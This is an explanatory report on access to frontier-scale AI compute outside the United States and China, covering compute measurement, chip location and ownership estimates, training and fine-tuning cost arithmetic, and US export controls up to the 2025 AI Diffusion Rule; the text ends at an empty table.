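# Access to frontier-scale AI compute outside the United States and China

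## Who has AI computing power and how it is measured

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or "compute", is the capacity to train and run AI models. In practice it means specialised chips and time to use them. American companies hold most of the world's supply, and China is a distant second. Governments and firms elsewhere, from Germany and India to the Gulf states, mostly have to buy chips under American export law or rent time on chips that others own.

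An AI chip does very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally for video games), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that one manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how many chips, data centres and models the AI industry has, and much of what the public knows about compute is based on its work.

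One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them with fast networking to work on the same job. Such a group is called a cluster. A country's largest cluster can matter more than its total computing power, because chips spread across many small data centres are hard to use together for one large training run. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

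Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model over huge amounts of data and repeatedly correcting it. Fine-tuning continues that process on new data, starting from a model that already works, and uses a small fraction of the original compute. Inference means running a finished model, which happens every time a user asks it something. Inference is much easier to distribute than training because a single answer needs comparatively few chips, so a country can serve a model on hardware that could not have trained it. Inference still uses a lot of compute in total. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to inference and the rest to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

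The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers. The total FLOP gives the size of a training run, and about 10^26 is a reasonable working figure for a frontier-scale model, meaning one that took about as much compute as the leading laboratories' current models. For a stock of chips the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after Nvidia's H100. That chip's specification is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The conversion, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sets out, is simple:

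H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). By May 2026 the world had around 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

This unit measures chips' theoretical performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses it too, but notes that it leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast data moves in and out of that memory, and how good the software is. These omissions can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The omissions probably matter most for Chinese figures, since Huawei's chips may do worse in real work than their rated speed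 suggests.

Figures for shares of world compute also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At either rate, a country that bought a large stock of chips and then stopped buying would lose more than half its share within a year.

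### US export law in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers American export controls. A company needs a licence from BIS to send an item on its control list to a restricted country or user. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses them, while "case-by-case review" gives the applicant a real chance. In January 2026, BIS moved chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, on conditions that include a third-party performance test in the United States and proof of sufficient supply for American customers, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Whether a chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing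 performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which is above the main threshold of 4,800 set in October 2023. The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes half as fast. Because the chips come from Taiwan, the controls would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to certain goods made abroad if their maker used American technology or software, or a plant whose key equipment derives from either. TSMC's factories depend on such equipment, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can need a licence from BIS even if it never enters the United States.

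### Where the chips stand

A country may be said to "have" compute because the chips are on its territory, because its companies own them, or because its developers use them. The chips, their owners and their users are often in different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same mismatch across the AI supply chain, from materials to finished models. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. They warn that neither a company's headquarters nor a position's location by itself gives a government control.

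The best current figures on where AI compute is located come from a tool that Epoch AI released in October 2026. According to these figures, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

The American share of new compute is also rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that repeats Epoch's yearly numbers, puts it at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The share that went to China and everyone else therefore fell from nearly two fifths to a little over one fifth. Because the total is growing about 2.5 times a year, those countries still get more computing power each year than the year before, but they are falling behind the US.

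China has about 18% of AI chips by number but 10% of AI computing power, because it relies on less powerful chips, partly as a result of export controls.

Epoch AI works mainly from customs records. It can do so because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so most chips must pass through customs before anyone can use them. But the records depend on accurate declarations, and the importing and exporting countries' figures do not always match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a discrepancy that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Chips hidden from customs, or sent on to a third country under another description, can end up in the wrong national total.

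Instead of following trade, an older count listed individual clusters from public reports. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in that list as of May 2025 and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal. Such a list leaves out clusters that don't appear in public reports. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

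Two methods with different weaknesses both put the United States' share of AI computing power at roughly three quarters, which is a good reason to believe that figure. They agree less well on China, where the older list gives a lower bound of 15% and a later estimate gives 10%. The older list missed clusters outside China as well as inside it, so it could have overstated China's share by undercounting the total.

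The cluster list also includes many sites that had not yet been built. For example, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a 3-gigawatt one in South Korea from their announced electricity supply and completion dates, and marked the results as very rough. Planned electricity supply does not guarantee that a site will get chips, which also depends on licences and funding.

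### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share includes their chips in other countries, so it measures something different from the similar 72% above, which covers all chips in the United States, whoever owns them. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden, for example, counts towards Microsoft's total when compute is measured by owner and Sweden's when it is measured by location.

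Google holds around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world's total, mostly in TPUs it designed. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the total, less than any of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI starts from chip makers' reported sales and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Where the evidence is thin, it runs many simulations over the plausible range and publishes the middle result. This method has several weaknesses. Chip makers book a sale when they deliver, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. Some data centres have joint owners. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips.

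For most countries, though, the more serious problem is that this data does not show them separately. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of all chips under "Other", which covers every owner that is not a big cloud company, a leading AI developer or Chinese. A government therefore cannot use the data to compare how much compute its own firms and its neighbours' firms own.

### Who uses them

Ownership of AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together that is about 6 million, or roughly 30% of the world's total. The rest runs recommendation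 systems, cloud customers' programs, smaller developers' models and other work.

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the company's disclosure that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. It assumed that OpenAI's chips resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, divided the power among them according to what each type of server draws, and converted the result to H100e, which gave 1.74 million, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, $16.3 billion in 2025, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because it relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

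Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's AI data centres will reach a total of about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. One American company was using about that much a year earlier, though the two figures may not define power in exactly the same way.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only American developers, and nobody has published a comparable count for the rest of the world. Counting is hardest where users rent chips across borders. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), described the situation in early November 2026: the controls governed where a chip went but not who used it, so Nvidia's chips could legally sit in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen logged in. Later that month BIS issued a rule aimed at large-scale renting of this kind, according to Business Standard's *US moves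 to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that such remote access would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026, three quarters of it from Southeast Asia. According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), the institute says the quantity is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each uses, and Chinese firms disclose very little.

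China is the only country for which the available estimates show how much the total depends on which chips are counted. Its companies' legally bought and domestically made chips come to a little more than 1 million H100e, or just over 5% of the world's total. Adding smuggled chips, for which the middle estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000 H100e, brings the figure to about 2 million. ChinaTalk also tried to include chips rented abroad and estimated 2.8 million, or about 14% of the world's total. It reached that figure by two independent methods: one author added up every channel of supply, and another worked backwards from what China's models would need. The dates of these estimates do not line up exactly, and ChinaTalk is confident of its own only to within a factor of ten. Still, the 5% and 14% figures may be consistent, because they count different chips.

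### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, researchers at Oxford, made the first attempt at a world map of this kind in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They wanted to know which states had AI chips within their jurisdiction, because a state can more easily impose rules on AI systems if the chips are there. They recorded which types of GPU the largest cloud companies offered in each of their public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres in one area from which a company rents out computing.

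They sorted countries into three classes. "Compute North" countries hosted chips powerful enough for developing models. "Compute South" countries hosted weaker or older chips, better suited to running models trained elsewhere. "Compute Desert" countries, the majority of the world, hosted no public cloud GPUs.

An advantage of this method is that anyone can check it, because cloud companies advertise what they rent out. But it records the type of chip and not the number, so a European country with one modest cloud region of good GPUs is put in the same class as the United States. It also leaves out government supercomputers and private clusters, such as the ones SpaceX built for its own models.

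Later data support the finding of extreme concentration and, if anything, strengthen it, since Epoch's estimates show one member of Compute North with far more compute than all the others combined. The division between North and South has held up less well. It depended on which chips were good enough for training in 2024, and Nvidia has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin. A country that qualified as North with the chips of that time and bought none afterwards would now look much more like the South.

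The scheme is harder to apply to Southeast Asia. According to The Korea Times, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. By the census's criteria, such chips would put Thailand in the North, as a country that hosts compute for developing models, even though the model would be Chinese.

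## What training or adapting a frontier-scale model takes

The size of a training run depends on how large the model is and how much text it learns from. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication by the parameter and an addition to a running total, and working out how to correct the parameter takes roughly four more. The formula includes only the parameters used per token because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which have a huge number of parameters but use a small part of them for any one token. Training a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token on 83 trillion tokens takes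 about 10^26 FLOP, the working figure for a frontier-scale model.

A second formula gives what a cluster can deliver:

FLOP delivered = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 to check both formulas. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. Meta reported utilisation of roughly 40%.

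### The arithmetic of one large run

Suppose a developer wants to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days on H100s. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the run needs about 32,500 chips.

Each chip needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the cluster draws about 45 MW. The run takes 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140–210 million at $2–3 per chip-hour.

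Training for twice as long halves the number of chips needed and leaves the cost about the same. Utilisation matters more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed only 15 to 35% for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, whose H800 chips have the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 25% rather than 40%, the example run needs 52,000 chips and costs 60% more. A team that has never run a cluster of this size should probably plan for utilisation closer to 25% than to 40%. A developer that manages to train with 8-bit numbers can in principle halve the number of chips, since the H100 handles them twice as fast.

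### Renting and buying

The range of $2–3 an hour is now somewhat low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that capacity without a long contract had sold out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of completed deals for October 2026 and a much higher median of advertised prices. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the prices the cloud company Nebius has charged for on-demand chips since 1 October.

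The same sum for a newer chip uses Nvidia's B200, which has a peak of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The run then needs about 14,300 chips, 31 million chip-hours and, at roughly 2 kW per chip, 29 MW. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) has a market price for late November. At these prices a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost:

| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
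|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $165 million |
| H100, completed deals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $192 million |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $248 million |
| H100, Nebius on demand, October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $316 million |
| B200, Nebius on demand, October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $8.50 | $262 million |
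| B200, implied market price, November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $9.52 | $294 million |

At Nebius's list prices, the same work costs about a sixth less on the newer chip. But those prices are meant for small customers, and a buyer shouldn't expect to get 14,300 chips at them, or to get that many at short notice at any price. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for the B200 had risen 120% since January 2026, and that even six-year-old chips cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

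Buying the servers for the example run would take about $1.8 billion at the start, nine or ten times the rent for the 90 days. The run would need about 4,060 eight-chip H200 servers, which cost about $450,000 each, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. H200s are as fast as H100s but have more memory. The total excludes the building and the network between the servers.

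Over several years, owning chips is much cheaper than renting them for a country that has enough work to keep them busy, but hardly cheaper for one that wants to train a single model. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre full of recent Nvidia chips costs its owner $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including the hardware, the building and the electricity. At about 500 chips per megawatt, that is $17,000 per chip per year, or a little under $2 an hour, less than a quarter of Nebius's price for a B200. The estimate is for one of the large American cloud companies, which borrow cheaply and buy in bulk, so a smaller owner would pay more. The hourly figure also spreads the cost over every hour of the year. An owner who trained for 90 days and then left 14,300 chips idle until the next year would pay about $240 million a year, nearly as much as renting them for the 90 days.

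### Why the final run is the smaller part

These sums cover only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Before it starts, developers test ideas in many smaller runs, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute budget of about $5 billion in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, they estimated 12.3% of $216 million and 22.6% of $141 million, respectively.

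If the same shares applied to a final run of $192 million, the whole development effort would need between $0.85 billion and $2 billion of compute. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates for each have wide margins of error. But the companies differ in country, size and business, and final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the spending at all three.

The final run starts with pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computation in this stage and runs at lower chip utilisation than pretraining. The factor-of-6 formula therefore underestimates the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

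Serving users takes compute beyond what training takes. Reading or generating a token takes about two operations per parameter used, a third of what training on a token takes. Serving has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For the example model, that is 250 trillion tokens, or 250,000 for each of a billion users. A national service would be far smaller. If ten million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the model would need about 4,700 H100s at 10% utilisation, a seventh of the cluster that trained it, for as long as the service ran.

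The leading laboratories have much more computing power than any single training run uses. The 32,500 H100s in the example are less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's full capacity could have finished the run in under two days, and the half it devoted to R&D could have supported 27 such runs at once. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five laboratories that Epoch AI tracks, had the equivalent of 19 such clusters.

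These totals are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the price of the example run in less than two days. A government that pays for one run of 10^26 FLOP gets something valuable, but not a laboratory that can repeat it every few months.

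### How much compute the frontier really needs

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Laboratories normally keep such figures secret. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms, not just more compute.

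The figure includes reinforcement learning but not experiments, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more, which seems likely. McCandlish also said that some of the models used considerably less and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. So other laboratories' best models may need more than 10^26, and many good models need less.

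A newer model does not always take more compute to train than its predecessor. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and by an index of capabilities after all training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Better training after the first stage raised the score more here than a better base model did, which is encouraging for a country that starts from someone else's base model, provided it knows how to do the later training.

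Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the speed of algorithmic progress in general. They combined 1,324 test results for 179 models into one capability score per model, and then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much additional compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the recipe is the same and only the compute differs, so the slope shows the effect of compute alone. The average was 0.168. With that value, b rose by about 0.3 a year among frontier models, which means that the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

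At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 5,400 H100s for 90 days next year and 900 the year after, and the rent would fall from $192 million today to about $5 million in two years. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the factor could be anything from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family is used for k. Ho and colleagues also assumed that algorithms improve at the same speed for large runs as for small ones, because they had too little data to test this.

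### Do better algorithms help followers or leaders?

A sixfold fall in cost every year helps countries with little compute reach a fixed level, such as a model that can handle government correspondence in the national language. It does less to help them keep up with the frontier, because the leaders can use the same algorithms on more chips.

In the formula that Ho and colleagues used, a leader and a follower with the same algorithms have the same b, so the difference in their capabilities is k times the logarithm of the ratio of their training compute. For a tenfold ratio, that is 0.39 points. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be about eight months behind, and one with a hundredth would be about 17 months behind. Faster algorithmic progress that both sides share doesn't change the gap in points, but it shortens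 the gap in months because the frontier moves faster.

Followers might do better than that if they could use ideas that leaders had already discovered. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is mostly sceptical that this would work for companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Finding new algorithms takes compute for experiments, and some of the best algorithms help more at larger scale. Copying does work, as when academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy from followers too, and more easily when the followers publish their models.

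Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers most. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a much weaker model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 72.6% on a school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

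The record so far fits this fairly well. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Chinese companies with much less compute than OpenAI make many of these models. With equal algorithms and a tenfold gap in compute, the predicted lag would be eight months. Distillation may account for some of the difference.

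The gap may not stay so small, for two reasons. A follower can distil only from models that it can use, and the leaders could keep their best ones for themselves or for selected customers. The leaders also have more chips to run AI models that do AI research. McCandlish expects AI to take on more of the research into algorithms, which could turn a lead in compute into a lead in unpublished algorithms. Efficiency gains therefore probably help leaders stay ahead, even as they help followers match the leaders' earlier models.

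### What a run needs besides chips

Chips in a cluster have to exchange results many times a minute, and connections between servers are much slower than those inside them. Each H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with the seven others in its server, but typically only about 50 with chips in other servers. Engineers therefore divide the model so that the parts that communicate most are close together. Even with good chips, a cluster with a slow network has low utilisation. Large clusters also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A team needs software that saves progress often and restarts training without the failed hardware.

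Drawing 45 MW for 90 days uses about 98 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $8 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 4% of the rent for the chips. Getting a grid connection that can supply 45 MW to one site is harder, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes power as the factor that decides where such centres are built. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the world's most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 MW and $7 billion of hardware, and that the power needs of the leading machines were doubling every year. If that continues, the leading machine in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, two hundred times as much as the example cluster.

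Epoch AI estimates that an entire one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the same cost per megawatt, the 29 MW that the B200 cluster needs would cost about $1.1 billion up front. The actual cost would probably be higher, because small sites spread their fixed costs over less capacity. Cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI has given a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt when the power for cooling and other overheads is counted too.

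Building a data center takes from a few months to several years. xAI got the first 100,000 chips of Colossus running in 122 days by using an existing factory and bringing in its own gas turbines. A new site that has to wait for permits and power lines takes much longer, and the delay varies by country. Installing the chips is quick. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to do it in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

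Delays shorten the time that chips are useful for training frontier models. According to Epoch AI, the last frontier model trained on a given chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release. A government that orders today's chips for a building that opens in two years could lose half of that time. The H100 came out in 2022, so by this measure it is near the end of its usefulness for frontier training, although it still works well for smaller jobs.

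Training data is scarcer for languages with little written text than for English. The example model needs 83 trillion tokens, more than five times what Llama 3.1 used. No small language has nearly that much text, so even a "national" model learns mostly from English and other large languages, and only a small part of its data is in the local language. Developers can add synthetic text, but generating it also takes compute.

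People who have done this work are scarce, and a few companies employ most of them. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. A team of 200 at the American rate would cost $70 million a year, which anyone who can pay for the chips can afford. It is harder to persuade experienced people to move to a project with a fiftieth of the compute they have now. A new team can and should learn by training smaller models first, because a mistake in a run of 10^26 FLOP can waste tens of millions of dollars.

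Finally, the developer has to protect the model from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Anyone who copies that file has the model without paying for the training. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal a model's weights (its parameters), from bribing staff to breaking into the supply chain. It judged that nobody could yet reliably keep out the most capable states. Open-weight developers avoid this problem by giving the model away, but a government that wants its own model for defence or intelligence work can't do that.

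### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

Most countries will never need to do any of this, because they can start from an open-weight model and train it further. The first formula still applies. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes

6 × 70 billion × 200 billion = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of the frontier-scale run. At 40% utilisation about 27 H100s can do it in 90 days, and at $2.74 an hour the rent is about $160,000. A university could afford that.

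Two hundred billion tokens is also a lot for fine-tuning, enough to make a model much better at a new language. Many projects use far fewer. Epoch AI notes that developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into other models with about 4 billion tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that takes 1,200 chip-hours, or a little over $3,000, not counting the cost of generating the text. As with large runs, failed attempts and experiments multiply the cost, but even ten times $160,000 is less than 1% of the price of a frontier-scale run.

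Memory is often a tighter limit than speed. In ordinary full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, the cluster has to hold about 16 bytes for each one:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which shows in which direction to correct it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that small corrections don't disappear in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the usual training method needs to choose the size of each step

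A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.1 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the job needs at least 14 H100s, and more in practice because intermediate results also take up memory. The 27 chips in the example have enough.

Very large open-weight models are a different matter, since all of their parameters have to be in memory even though only a few of them work on any one token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion and uses 32 billion. For fine-tuning on 200 billion tokens the two requirements come out as follows:

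| Model | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Memory at 16 bytes per parameter | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, all used | 8.4 × 10^22 | 27 | 1.1 TB | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 14 | 10.7 TB | 134 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 12 | 16 TB | 200 |

Kimi K2 needs less than half the computation of the 70-billion-parameter model but fourteen times as many chips to hold it. On 200 H100s at 40% utilisation, the job would take six days, so renting them would cost only around $75,000. However, the user has to find 200 chips in one place with fast connections between them, and people who can divide a trillion-parameter model among 25 servers. A country whose researchers have a few dozen chips at each of ten universities can't do it, even if those chips total more than 200.

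Training takes fewer chips if each has more memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes, so 114 of them could hold Kimi K2 during training. Developers can also avoid full fine-tuning by using LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Most of the model then needs only 2 bytes per parameter, or half a byte if it is compressed to 4-bit numbers. With that compression, a 70-billion-parameter model fits on a single H100, and Kimi K2 fits, with little room to spare, on one server of eight. LoRA works well for teaching a model a particular task or style. It is probably less suitable for teaching a language that the model barely knows, because a small set of new parameters can learn only a limited amount.

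## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the bargaining that replaced it

American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the machines used to make them, to China. It had concluded that China's military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Vietnam and parts of Central Asia. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it also began requiring a licence to send the chips anywhere to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer legally avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

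Every shipment of chips to a country on the 2023 list needed a licence. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of RAND gave the example of the UAE, where Microsoft needed one licence to bring in chips for its data centre and G42, an Emirati AI company, needed another for its own. Shipments to most of the world, including India, Malaysia and Poland, needed none. Malaysia took advantage of this to expand its data centres. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) puts their capacity at 100 MW in 2023 and a projected 3.5 GW by 2027, of which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 MW.

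### How the rule worked

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a few days before it left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mostly on the destination country.

Eighteen partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members, could keep buying chips without a licence if the buyer certified, among other things, that it would not pass them on to firms from outside the group. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, remained shut out. All other countries were in a middle group, so India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland faced the same limits as Yemen. The rule considered where a buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located, so an Indian company's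 German branch was not treated as a German buyer.

Buyers in the middle group had three ways to get chips:

- **Small orders.** Each owner could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips did not count towards the national cap.
- **The national cap.** BIS would normally approve licences until a country had 790 million TPP installed, a total meant to last from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse them. It could double the cap for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.
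- **Approved operators.** A data centre company that met strict security conditions could get far more, and its chips did not count towards the national cap either.

A company from the United States or a partner country needed only one approval to build data centers almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute within the US and partner countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the US. A company from the middle group needed a separate approval for each country, and its compute limit in each country rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set those limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need.

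The last column shows how much training these limits allowed, calculated with the formula for what a cluster can deliver. It assumes that all the chips work on one run for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Route | Limit (TPP) | H100s | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
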